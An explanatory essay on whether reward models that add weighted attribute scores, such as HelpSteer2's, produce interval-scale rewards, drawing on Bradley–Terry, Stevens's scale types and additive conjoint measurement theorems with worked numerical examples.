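# Does an additive structure give multi-attribute reward models interval meaning?

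## Reward models, attribute scores and kinds of scale

A reward model assigns a response to a prompt a number meant to reflect how good people find it. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a language model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Some reward models produce the number in one step, while others first score the response on several qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and then take a weighted sum of those scores.

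Measurement theory studies when numbers can represent facts that are not themselves numerical. One of its theorems shows that if preferences meet certain conditions, a sum of this kind can represent them, and the differences between sums then carry information. If the theorem applied to a reward model that adds attribute scores, the step from a reward of 2 to a reward of 4 would be twice the step from 1 to 2 in more than an arithmetic sense. Whether it applies depends on what the model's numbers represent, and so on how developers produce them.

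### From comparisons to a number

Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. An annotator typically sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the same subject, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into this number, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

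To get from choices to numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to an independent proposal by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends on their rewards r(A) and r(B) as follows:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

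Taking the logarithm of the odds gives a simpler form:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

If A and B have equal rewards, people should choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected) over all pairs in the data. For a single pair, this quantity is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and 1.31 when the chosen response's reward is lower by 1.

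The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. A developer can add 100 to every reward without changing any prediction, so choices alone cannot determine where zero lies. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, concludes that the rewards are not identifiable without a further constraint, such as the common one that they sum to zero. Doubling every reward, however, does change the predictions. A lead of 1 becomes a lead of 2, and the predicted share of choices going to the response with the higher reward rises from 73% to 88%.

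Rewards for language models can be shifted even more freely, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that adding a different constant for each prompt x, which replaces r with r + f(x), leaves the predicted choices unchanged. So a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

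Differences between Bradley–Terry rewards are meaningful if the model describes people's choices correctly, because each difference is then the log-odds of a choice. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time, and real choices may not fit this pattern. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, point out that for an arbitrary set of choice frequencies, no numbers that fit the model exist. A single choice also reveals the direction of a preference but not its strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, observe that standard RLHF data consist of such choices, so any information about strength has to come from how the network generalizes from one comparison to another. None of this involves attributes or adding them up, so if addition gives rewards interval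 meaning, it must do so in a different way.

### Attribute scores and their weighted sum

Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 dataset provides an example of attribute scores. It contains 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Written guidelines describe each level. A response scores 4 on correctness if it is accurate and leaves out nothing necessary, 3 if it omits a little but does not mislead, 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information, and 0 if everything in it is wrong. A higher score for complexity or verbosity does not mean a better response. Verbosity runs from 0, as concise as possible, to 4, lengthy given what the prompt asked for.

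In one example from the guidelines, the prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 on the five attributes, in the order above. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. A response's profile is the list of its levels on all the attributes.

Wang and colleagues trained a network to output five numbers for any response, one for each attribute, by shrinking the squared gap between the outputs and the annotators' ratings. No comparisons enter into it. To get a single reward R from the attribute scores s₁, …, s₅, one multiplies each by a weight and adds:

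R = Σ wᵢsᵢ = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅

With illustrative weights of 1 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 0 on the other attributes, the one-word answer scores 12 and the full sentence scores 11.

Wang and colleagues used a tuned sum of this kind to select training examples. They had a language model write ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, then kept the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt as a pair of good and bad examples for further training. Only the order of the ten sums matters for this use. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the general point that, when the aim is to find better responses, it is enough to learn the reward up to a transformation that preserves order. Wang and colleagues also fed the sum into a reinforcement learning algorithm, after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.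 That algorithm responds to the size of the rewards, so it matters whether those sizes are meaningful.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The usual framing of this question goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classified scales by their admissible transformations, which are the rescalings that preserve everything the numbers represent. The more such transformations a scale allows, the less we can learn from its numbers.

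On an ordinal scale, every increasing transformation is admissible, because only the order of the numbers carries information. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, which mineralogists establish by seeing which mineral scratches which. Relabeling hardnesses 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 50 and 51 would lose no information. On an interval scale, the only admissible transformations are x → ax + b with a greater than zero, which can move the zero and change the unit. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit is the standard example.

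Suppes and Zinnes built a test of meaning on this idea. They define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia article, applies the test to the claim that a day at 90°F is twice as warm as a day at 45°F. In Celsius the temperatures are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of about four and a half, so the claim's truth depends on the temperature scale. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the maximum temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, and the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

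Suppose that responses A, B and C to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying by 3 and adding 5 changes the zero and unit of the scale, giving 8, 11 and 17. Replacing the original rewards with 0, 10 and 11 also keeps the order, but no change of zero and unit would produce those numbers.

| Statement | Rewards 1, 2, 4 | After a change of zero and unit: 8, 11, 17 | After another increasing transformation: 0, 10, 11 |
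|---|---|---|---|
| C is above B, and B is above A | True | True | True |
| The gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B | True (2 and 1) | True (6 and 3) | False (1 and 10) |
| The average of A and C is above B | True (2.5 and 2) | True (12.5 and 11) | False (5.5 and 10) |
| The reward of C is twice the reward of B | True | False | False |

Of these statements, only the ranking is meaningful if the rewards form an ordinal scale. If they form an interval scale, the comparisons of gaps and of averages are also meaningful. The comparison of averages has some practical interest because it bears on whether a chatbot that gives A half the time and C half the time does better than one that always gives B. The statement that C's reward is twice B's requires a fixed zero, which an interval scale lacks.

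We cannot tell from the numbers 1, 2 and 4 alone which kind of scale they belong to. Suppes and Zinnes say that to determine the scale type, one must know what facts the numbers represent and how. They also warn against "pseudopointer instruments", devices whose readings nobody has shown to correspond to an established measurement. A kitchen scale is not one, because someone has checked it against known weights. A neural network that outputs rewards may well be one, and reporting the rewards to four decimal places is no evidence either way.

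Wang and colleagues describe the HelpSteer2 ratings as "ordinal scores". The guidelines put the levels of correctness in order but don't make the step from 0 to 1 equal to the step from 3 to 4. Stevens warned that a mean computed from ordinal data is in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he allowed that psychologists often got useful results that way. Weighted sums have the same problem. Suppose one response scores 4 on correctness and 1 on coherence, and another scores 3 on both. With equal weights, the sums are 5 and 6, so the second response ranks higher. If we relabel the five levels of correctness as 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, their order stays the same, but the sums become 17 and 12, and the first response ranks higher. A new weight on correctness could restore the original ranking of this pair, but no single weight would do so for every possible pair of score profiles.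 So if the attribute scores are merely ordinal, even the order of their weighted sums depends partly on how the levels are labeled.

This problem would not arise if correctness were on an interval scale. Moving its zero would add the same amount to every sum, and halving its weight would offset doubling its scores.

### An additive formula and additive preferences

Calling a reward model additive may mean that its formula computes R by adding weighted attribute scores. Anyone can verify this by reading the code, and it is true regardless of what people prefer. The formula would still be additive if a developer drew the weights at random.

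The claim that people's preferences are additive is different. It means that each level of each attribute can be given a number, called a part-worth, so that the sums of part-worths put profiles in the same order as people do. Such numbers are called an additive representation of the preferences, and whether they exist depends on what people prefer. Suppose that people prefer a long answer to a short one when both are correct, because the detail is useful, but prefer the short one when both are wrong, because it wastes less of their time. The part-worth of "long" would then have to be higher than that of "short" to match the first preference and lower to match the second, which is impossible. A developer can still fit an additive formula to these people's choices, but it will get some of them wrong.

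Preferences can also be additive when the reward formula is not a sum. Suppose a reward is correctness multiplied by coherence, each scored from 1 to 5 so that neither is zero. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the two logarithms, and taking logarithms preserves order, so people whose choices follow this reward have additive preferences. Luce and Narens (1983) describe the same situation in classical physics, where scientists conventionally write quantities as products that they could equally well write as sums.

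According to Luce and Narens, additive representations of the qualitative structures they consider are unique up to a positive linear transformation, and so form an interval scale. The qualitative structure here is the order in which people rank the profiles, not the formula inside a reward model. If people's preferences are additive, their part-worths form an interval scale, but a reward R = Σ wᵢsᵢ is on that scale only if each term wᵢsᵢ matches the part-worths of its attribute, up to a choice of zero for each attribute and one unit common to them all. Whether the preferences are additive is an empirical question that requires evidence about people's choices.

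## The independence conditions and the theorem that yields an interval scale

Additive conjoint measurement is the branch of measurement theory that starts from a ranking of profiles and determines whether part-worths exist for it and, if so, how much choice there is in their values. Johnston (1966), in *The Conjoint Measurement Problem*, introduces it through a psychologist who studies how loud pure tones sound. A listener can tell which of two tones is louder but cannot report a loudness in units. Length can be measured by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting them, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction for decision analysts. This method does not work for loudness, or for responses, since combining two mediocre answers does not make one that is twice as good.

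Conjoint measurement instead gets its standard from trade-offs. Johnston's psychologist has one dial for frequency and another for intensity. If a certain turn of the frequency dial makes a tone exactly as loud as a certain turn of the intensity dial does, the psychologist can use either turn as a standard for measuring further turns of the other dial. For responses, a gain in correctness can likewise serve as the standard for measuring gains in brevity.

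Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959, printed 1960) proved a theorem of this kind for attributes that vary continuously, using a result by G. Thomsen about three families of parallel lines in a plane. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an algebraic version in 1964, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed it further in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) argues that the algebraic approach is better, and Bouyssou and Pirlot describe the topological approach as more restrictive. The conditions below are the algebraic ones.

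### Weak order and independence

Suppose one person ranks responses by correctness and brevity, with higher levels better on both. The pair (3, 1) denotes a response at level 3 of correctness and level 1 of brevity.

The person's preferences form a weak order if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two profiles, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means, for example, that someone who ranks (3, 1) at least as high as (2, 2), and (2, 2) at least as high as (1, 3), also ranks (3, 1) at least as high as (1, 3).

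Sensible people can violate transitivity. A reader may not notice the difference between 100 and 110 words, or between 110 and 120, and so on up to 300, yet still prefer 100 words to 300. Bouyssou and Pirlot make the same point about rods that differ slightly in length. Completeness can fail when several people's rankings are pooled. Johnston notes that if voters each rank the candidates, there is no way to tell whether one voter prefers candidate x more than another prefers candidate y. The theorem assumes a single order, and rankings from several annotators do not automatically form one.

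Independence, also called single cancellation, means that the order of two levels of an attribute is the same whatever the common levels of the other attributes. If the person prefers (2, 1) to (1, 1), they must also prefer (2, 3) to (1, 3). Additivity requires this because the shared level contributes the same amount to both sums. With u₁ for the part-worths of correctness and u₂ for those of brevity, the preference for (2, 1) means that

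u₁(2) + u₂(1) > u₁(1) + u₂(1)

Subtracting u₂(1) from both sides and adding u₂(3) gives the preference for (2, 3). The people who like long answers when they are correct and short ones when they are wrong violate independence, and so do Bouyssou and Pirlot's gourmets, who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, decision analysts accept independence almost universally, even though cases where it fails are easy to find. Many analysts blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. In the example of answer length, a developer might replace length with the number of words the reader didn't need, and independence might then hold.

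Independence in this sense is a property of people's preferences and is unrelated to correlation between scores. Correctness and helpfulness scores may be correlated across a dataset even though people's preferences between levels of correctness stay the same at every level of helpfulness.

### Double cancellation

Independence does not settle how a person trades one attribute against another. Suppose the person ranks (2, 1) at least as high as (1, 2), so that going from level 1 to level 2 is worth at least as much in correctness as in brevity. Suppose they also rank (3, 2) at least as high as (2, 3), so that going from level 2 to level 3 is worth at least as much in correctness as in brevity. If the preferences are additive, then

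u₁(2) + u₂(1) ≥ u₁(1) + u₂(2)

u₁(3) + u₂(2) ≥ u₁(2) + u₂(3)

Adding the two inequalities puts u₁(2) and u₂(2) on both sides, where they cancel. What remains is

u₁(3) + u₂(1) ≥ u₁(1) + u₂(3)

The person must therefore rank (3, 1) at least as high as (1, 3). Double cancellation is this requirement applied to any three levels of each attribute. If each of two steps in correctness is worth at least as much as the matching step in brevity, the two correctness steps together must be worth at least as much as the two brevity steps together.

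A ranking can satisfy independence and still violate double cancellation. In the following table, 1 marks the worst of nine profiles and 9 the best:

| | Brevity 1 | Brevity 2 | Brevity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Correctness 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Correctness 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks rise from left to right in every row and from top to bottom in every column, so more correctness is always better, more brevity is always better, and independence holds. But (2, 1) ranks above (1, 2), with ranks of 3 and 2, and (3, 2) ranks above (2, 3), with ranks of 8 and 7. Double cancellation then requires (3, 1) to rank at least as high as (1, 3), but (3, 1) has rank 4 and (1, 3) has rank 5, so no part-worths can reproduce this ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a similar example, also with three levels of each attribute.

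If the person swapped the profiles ranked 4 and 5, an additive model would fit the order. Part-worths of 0, 5 and 8 for the levels of correctness and 0, 4 and 6 for those of brevity would give sums of 0, 4 and 6 in the top row, 5, 9 and 11 in the middle row, and 8, 12 and 14 in the bottom row. Without the swap, no increasing transformation of the ranks, including a logarithm, would turn them into sums of part-worths.

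### Standard sequences

The conditions so far concern only whether part-worths exist. To see where equal intervals come from, suppose that the attributes have many levels. Let correctness be the share of a response's claims that are true, and let brevity be measured by word count, with fewer words better. We start from a 400-word response with 60% of its claims true and use the improvement from 60% to 70% as the unit of measurement.

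An interviewer asks the person how short a 60% response would have to be to be exactly as good as a 70% response of 400 words. Say the person answers 300 words. If the preferences are additive,

u₁(60%) + u₂(300) = u₁(70%) + u₂(400)

and therefore

u₂(300) − u₂(400) = u₁(70%) − u₁(60%)

Cutting the response from 400 words to 300 is thus worth the same as going from 60% to 70%. The interviewer then repeats the question from the new word count:

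| The 60% response must be as good as | Word count the person gives | Part-worth of that word count |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 400 words | 300 | 1 |
| 70%, 300 words | 220 | 2 |
| 70%, 220 words | 160 | 3 |

We get the part-worths in the last column by setting u₁(60%) and u₂(400) to zero and u₁(70%) to 1. The word counts 400, 300, 220 and 160 form a standard sequence, a series of levels whose steps are each offset by the same change in another attribute. The steps are 100, 80 and 60 words long, but they are equal in preference. The interviewer asked only when two responses were equally good, never how much better one was than the other. A reward formula with a fixed weight per word would misrepresent this person's preferences, because it would give the cut from 400 words to 300 more value than the cut from 220 to 160.

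The interviewer can now use the cut from 400 words to 300 to measure correctness in turn. Suppose that a 78% response of 400 words is as good as a 70% response of 300 words, and that an 85% response of 400 words is as good as a 78% response of 300 words. Then 60%, 70%, 78% and 85% have part-worths of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding the part-worths gives a total for every combination:

| | 400 words | 300 words | 220 words | 160 words |
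|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% true | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 70% true | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 78% true | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 85% true | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If the numbers are right, the person must find any two responses with the same total equally good. Some of these equalities hold because the interviewer asked for them, such as the match between 60% and 160 words and 70% and 220 words. But nobody has asked the person to compare 70% and 220 words with 78% and 300 words, which also both total 3. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that this equality does not follow from transitivity, independence or a rich supply of levels. It needs a further assumption, the Thomsen condition, which is the version of double cancellation for equally good profiles. Here it requires that if 78% and 400 words match 60% and 220 words, and 60% and 300 words match 70% and 400 words, then 78% and 300 words match 70% and 220 words. In Johnston's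 tone example, the corresponding test is whether all the tones on a diagonal of such a table sound equally loud.

Finer sequences determine the part-worths of word counts that fall between members of the sequence. A response of 250 words falls between 300 and 220, so its part-worth is between 1 and 2. The interviewer can start again with a smaller improvement in correctness, chosen so that two equal steps reach 70%. This places 250 words between two neighboring multiples of one half. Halving the step again narrows the range further, and the part-worth is the one number in all these ranges.

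Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that this method relies on judgments of exact equality, which are less firm than preferences, and on imaginary alternatives, which are harder to judge than real ones. Errors also carry forward, so if the person says 300 words but should have said 310, every later word count in the sequence starts from the wrong place. Decision analysts seldom build standard sequences in practice, but the sequences explain how an interval scale could arise from a ranking alone.

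### Solvability and the Archimedean condition

The interviewer's questions have answers only if some word count makes the two responses equally good. Solvability is the condition that such levels exist. Luce and Tukey's version, as Johnston restates it, requires that for any profile and any level of one attribute, some level of the other attribute produces a match. This is demanding, because an answer in which every claim is false would have to become as good as a perfect one if it were short enough. Johnston notes that this assumption leads to an unbounded system, since each match lets us ask for another one further out.

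Restricted solvability is weaker and requires a match only when there are levels on either side of it. If a 60% response is better than a certain rival at 200 words and worse at 400, some length in between must make the two equally good. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the difference with a firm that weighs profit against its public image. Unrestricted solvability implies that, with enough profit, going into the cocaine market would be as attractive as an ordinary software project. Restricted solvability does not imply this. Both versions need attributes with fine gradations, which ratings from 0 to 4 lack.

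Without solvability, preferences can be additive without determining the part-worths. For example, suppose a person always puts correctness first and uses brevity only to break ties. If both attributes are rated from 0 to 4, the sum 5 × correctness + brevity reproduces this person's ranking, and so does 100 × correctness + brevity. The ranking doesn't determine how many steps of brevity a step of correctness is worth, because no gain in brevity ever offsets a loss of correctness.

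The Archimedean condition rules out differences so large that no finite number of equal steps could add up to them. Formally, any standard sequence that lies between two levels of its attribute must be finite. Suppose an endless series of small improvements in correctness, each worth the same saving in words, never reached the level of a fully correct response. The part-worths along the series would be 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the part-worth of full correctness would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does.

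### The theorem and its uniqueness clause

Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem for two attributes, each of which makes at least some difference to the person's preferences and satisfies restricted solvability. There are part-worths u₁ and u₂ such that

(x₁, x₂) ranks at least as high as (y₁, y₂) if and only if u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) ≥ u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂)

exactly when the preferences are a weak order and satisfy independence, the Thomsen condition and the Archimedean condition. Luce and Tukey's version has double cancellation in place of the Thomsen condition.

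Under these assumptions, additive preferences satisfy all four conditions, so a clear violation of any of them rules out an additive representation. Solvability is different, because the person who always puts correctness first violates it and still has additive preferences. If solvability fails, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but part-worths may still exist.

The theorem also includes a uniqueness clause. If u₁ and u₂ represent the preferences, any other additive representation comes from them by the transformation

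uᵢ → αuᵢ + βᵢ

with a positive number α that is the same for every attribute and a number βᵢ that may differ from one attribute to the next. The standard sequence makes it clear why. We chose 60% and 400 words as the zeros and the improvement from 60% to 70% as the unit, and the person's answers fixed everything else. Different zeros would change β₁ and β₂, and a different unit would change α.

The attributes must share α because part-worths also have to represent the trade-offs between attributes correctly. In the repaired table, the part-worths are 0, 5 and 8 for correctness and 0, 4 and 6 for brevity. Multiplying all six by 10 and then adding 3 to those for correctness leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling only those for correctness changes it, because the total of (2, 1) rises from 5 to 10 while the total of (1, 3) stays at 6, which moves (2, 1) above (1, 3).

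The total is therefore also on an interval scale. Replacing each uᵢ with αuᵢ + βᵢ multiplies the total by α and adds the sum of the βᵢ, which leaves ratios of differences between totals unchanged. In the table of percentages and word counts, the gap between totals of 2 and 6 is twice the gap between totals of 1 and 3 for any choice of zeros and unit.

The theorem does not give attributes separate importance weights. Any importance an attribute has is already reflected in the sizes of its part-worths. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider it a critical mistake to treat an additive representation as a weighted average and set the weights by asking people which attribute matters more.

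The uniqueness clause applies only to additive representations. Bouyssou and Pirlot observe that taking the exponential of each total turns the sum into a product of positive numbers, which ranks the profiles just as well. Totals of 1, 2 and 3 would become about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the two equal gaps would become about 4.7 and 12.7. The ranking alone gives no reason to prefer the sum to the product, so the totals are on an interval scale only if we choose to represent preferences by addition.

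### Three or more attributes

With three or more attributes, mutual independence makes double cancellation unnecessary. Mutual independence means that independence holds for every group of attributes, not only for single ones. For example, the ranking of all combinations of correctness and brevity must be the same at every level of coherence.

Independence for single attributes does not guarantee independence for groups of attributes. A person may always prefer more correctness, more brevity and more coherence, but give up a correct detail for brevity only if the response is coherent enough to follow. Each attribute then satisfies independence on its own, but the trade-off between correctness and brevity depends on coherence. With two attributes the distinction disappears, because the only groups are the single attributes and the full set. Bouyssou and Pirlot offer this as an informal explanation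 of why double cancellation is needed with two attributes and superfluous with more.

A short derivation shows the role of coherence. Let (3, 2, h) stand for a response with correctness 3, brevity 2 and coherence h. As before, suppose the person ranks (2, 1, h) at least as high as (1, 2, h), and (3, 2, h) at least as high as (2, 3, h).

1. By solvability, find a level of coherence k that makes (1, 1, k) exactly as good as (1, 2, h). The improvement from h to k is then worth the same as the step from brevity 1 to brevity 2. By independence for the pair of brevity and coherence, the match also holds at correctness 3, so (3, 1, k) is as good as (3, 2, h).
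2. The person ranks (2, 1, h) at least as high as (1, 2, h), which is as good as (1, 1, k). So (2, 1, h) ranks at least as high as (1, 1, k). Both have brevity 1, and by independence for the pair of correctness and coherence, the order stays the same at brevity 3. So (2, 3, h) ranks at least as high as (1, 3, k).
3. Now (3, 1, k) is as good as (3, 2, h), which ranks at least as high as (2, 3, h), which ranks at least as high as (1, 3, k). By transitivity, (3, 1, k) ranks at least as high as (1, 3, k).
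4. Those two responses are equally coherent. By independence for the pair of correctness and brevity, (3, 1) ranks at least as high as (1, 3) at every level of coherence.

This is double cancellation, which we never assumed. So if a suitable level k exists, the person whose nine ranks appear in the earlier table cannot satisfy mutual independence once coherence also varies.

That proviso matters because independence does not always imply the Thomsen condition without it. Gonzales, a researcher at the University of Paris 6, gives a counterexample in which only two of the attributes are solvable. An attribute with too few levels may have no such k, and then it cannot be used to measure the others.

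For three or more attributes, the theorem requires a weak order, mutual independence and the Archimedean condition, given restricted solvability on every attribute and at least three attributes that affect the order. The uniqueness clause is the same. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), the decision analyst Smith asks Dyer whether mutual independence, as discussed in Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, is enough to ensure additivity. Dyer agrees that it is, but has a reservation about cases where analysts define each attribute's value function separately.

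### From thirty conditions to four

In principle, testing mutual independence requires a separate check for each group of attributes that leaves out at least one. Five attributes, such as those of HelpSteer2, form 30 such groups: 5 single attributes, 10 pairs, 10 groups of three and 5 groups of four.

W. M. Gorman proved a theorem in 1968 that removes most of the independence conditions. Keeney (1976) restates it in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* before deriving a similar result for choices between gambles. Two groups of attributes overlap if they share at least one attribute and neither contains the other. If independence holds for two overlapping groups, it also holds for their union, their intersection, the attributes in each group that are not in the other, and the set of all attributes that belong to exactly one of the groups.

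Suppose that independence holds for helpfulness and correctness as a pair, and for correctness and coherence as a pair. Gorman's theorem then gives independence for all three attributes as a group, for each of them alone, and for helpfulness and coherence as a pair, although nobody has checked that pair. Gorman and Keeney also show how to chain such inferences when each new group overlaps an earlier one. For the five HelpSteer2 attributes, these four pairs are enough:

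- helpfulness and correctness
- correctness and coherence
- coherence and complexity
- complexity and verbosity

The other six pairs follow by combining pairs that share an attribute. For example, {correctness, coherence} and {coherence, complexity} give {correctness, complexity}. Combining that with {complexity, verbosity} gives {correctness, verbosity}, which combines with {helpfulness, correctness} to give {helpfulness, verbosity}. Unions of overlapping pairs then give all the groups of three, and further unions give the groups of four. Any other set of four pairs that connects all five attributes would also work, such as helpfulness paired with each of the others.

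Keeney expects that conditions on small groups of attributes will often be easier to verify, and a trade-off between two attributes is easier to think about than one among four. But checking a pair still takes many comparisons. With five levels per attribute, a pair has 25 combinations, and their ranking must be the same in all 125 settings of the other three attributes. Keeney's attributes also vary continuously, and Bouyssou and Pirlot infer mutual independence from a few pairs only under certain conditions, such as a sufficiently rich set of levels. With coarse ratings, four pairs that pass the test do not guarantee mutual independence.

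### Attributes with few levels

A different theorem covers finite sets of levels and does not assume solvability. It concerns lists of comparisons between profiles in which every level of every attribute appears as often on the left as on the right. If preferences are additive, the part-worths on the two sides of such a list have the same total, so the left-hand profile cannot rank at least as high as the right-hand one in every comparison and strictly higher in at least one. Lists of two comparisons give independence, and some lists of three give double cancellation. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that, for a finite set of profiles, an additive representation exists if and only if the preferences are complete and no list of any length breaks this rule. Checking lists up to a fixed length is not enough for all finite sets, so in larger tables a ranking can satisfy independence and double cancellation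 and still not be additive. For any given table, however, a computer can test whether the ranking is additive by checking whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

What the finite theorem does not provide is an interval scale. In an example adapted from Bouyssou and Pirlot, correctness has three levels and a response is either brief or long. From best to worst, a person ranks the six profiles as follows: high and brief, medium and brief, high and long, low and brief, medium and long, low and long. Two sets of part-worths both fit:

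| Level | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| High correctness | 3 | 3 |
| Medium correctness | 1 | 2 |
| Low correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Brief | 3 | 3 |
| Long | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A part-worth of 1 for medium correctness gives totals of 6, 4, 3.5, 3, 1.5 and 0.5, in the order of the ranking, and a part-worth of 2 gives 6, 5, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 0.5. Both sets fit the ranking, but the step from medium to high correctness is twice the step from low to medium in the first case and half of it in the second. No change of zero and unit turns one set into the other. With the other part-worths held constant, any value between 0.5 and 2.5 for medium correctness fits the ranking. If they may vary too, the ratio of the two steps can be any positive number, so the ranking does not determine how the steps compare in size, even though the person's preferences are perfectly additive.

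Adding levels or attributes adds inequalities, which tends to narrow the range of part-worths that fit. Exact ties can narrow it to a single possibility. If the person found a long response of medium correctness as good as a brief one of low correctness, and a long response of high correctness as good as a brief one of medium correctness, each step in correctness would equal the step from long to brief, so the two correctness steps would be equal. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite sets of levels make part-worths as unique as they are in the theorem with solvability. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that such exact matches between steps are exceptional with only a few levels.

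The uniqueness clause can also fail when some combinations of levels are missing. The theorems with solvability assume that people can rank every combination, including a fully correct response with no coherence. Bouyssou and Pirlot remark that results for incomplete sets of combinations are hard to obtain. Wakker (1991) examines such sets and gives an example in which an additive representation exists but is only an ordinal scale.

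## Which reward formulas are additive

The theorem applies to any ranking of profiles, including one that a reward formula produces. We can use algebra, without experiments, to check whether a formula's ranking satisfies independence and the other conditions.

### The HelpSteer2 score

Wang and colleagues combined three of the five HelpSteer2 attributes into what they call a goodness score:

R = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

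They picked these weights because this combination best separated good responses from bad ones in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the chosen response the higher reward. For their results on the benchmark, they searched for weights on all five attributes. For the reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B, the search found the same three weights as above, plus 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. The one-word answer "No" from the annotation guidelines scores 7.6 under both formulas, while the full sentence scores 6.95 with three attributes and 6.7 with five.

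No one asked people how much coherence they would give up for a step in correctness. The same search on a larger reward model, trained on the same ratings, gave correctness a weight of 0.74 and helpfulness a weight of apparently 0.3 (the paper prints "0, 3"). A step in correctness is worth about 1.2 steps in helpfulness under the first model's weights and about 2.5 under the second's. If the weights measured a trade-off in people's preferences, they should not depend so much on which network predicted the scores.

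The ranking by R still satisfies every condition that additivity requires, including mutual independence and double cancellation, because the weighted scores serve as part-worths. No set of comparisons based on R can violate these conditions.

None of this is evidence about people, because a developer who ranked a thousand responses by R and tested the ranking for double cancellation would find no violations even if the annotators had chosen their ratings at random.

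The formula's accuracy is also weak evidence of additivity. The two reward models chose correctly on 88.8% and 92.0% of RewardBench, with weights tuned on that benchmark. But when the chosen response scores higher on every attribute, any rule that rewards higher scores will pick it, whether the rule adds the scores, multiplies them or uses only the lowest. Only pairs with a trade-off between attributes can distinguish these rules, and overall accuracy combines both kinds of pair.

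### What a weighted sum assumes beyond additivity

An additive representation can assign any five part-worths to the five levels of correctness. In the HelpSteer2 score, they must be equally spaced at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, or be the same numbers expressed with a different zero and unit.

A weighted sum is a stronger assumption than a general additive model. With three attributes of five levels each, the additive model has 15 part-worths. Choosing a zero for each attribute and one common unit fixes four of them, and people's preferences determine the other 11. A weighted sum has three weights, and choosing the unit fixes one, so preferences determine only two.

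People can have additive preferences that no weighted sum fits. Suppose someone cares little whether a response is mostly wrong (correctness 1) or half wrong (2), but cares a lot whether it is half wrong or accurate with small omissions (3). With scores written as (correctness, coherence), this person prefers (1, 4) to (2, 3), because the step in coherence matters more to them than the lower step in correctness. They also prefer (3, 3) to (2, 4), because the upper step in correctness matters more than the same step in coherence. No weighted sum fits both preferences, since the first requires a larger weight on coherence and the second a larger weight on correctness. An additive model fits both if the three levels of correctness have part-worths of 0, 0.5 and 2.5 and the coherence step is worth 1.

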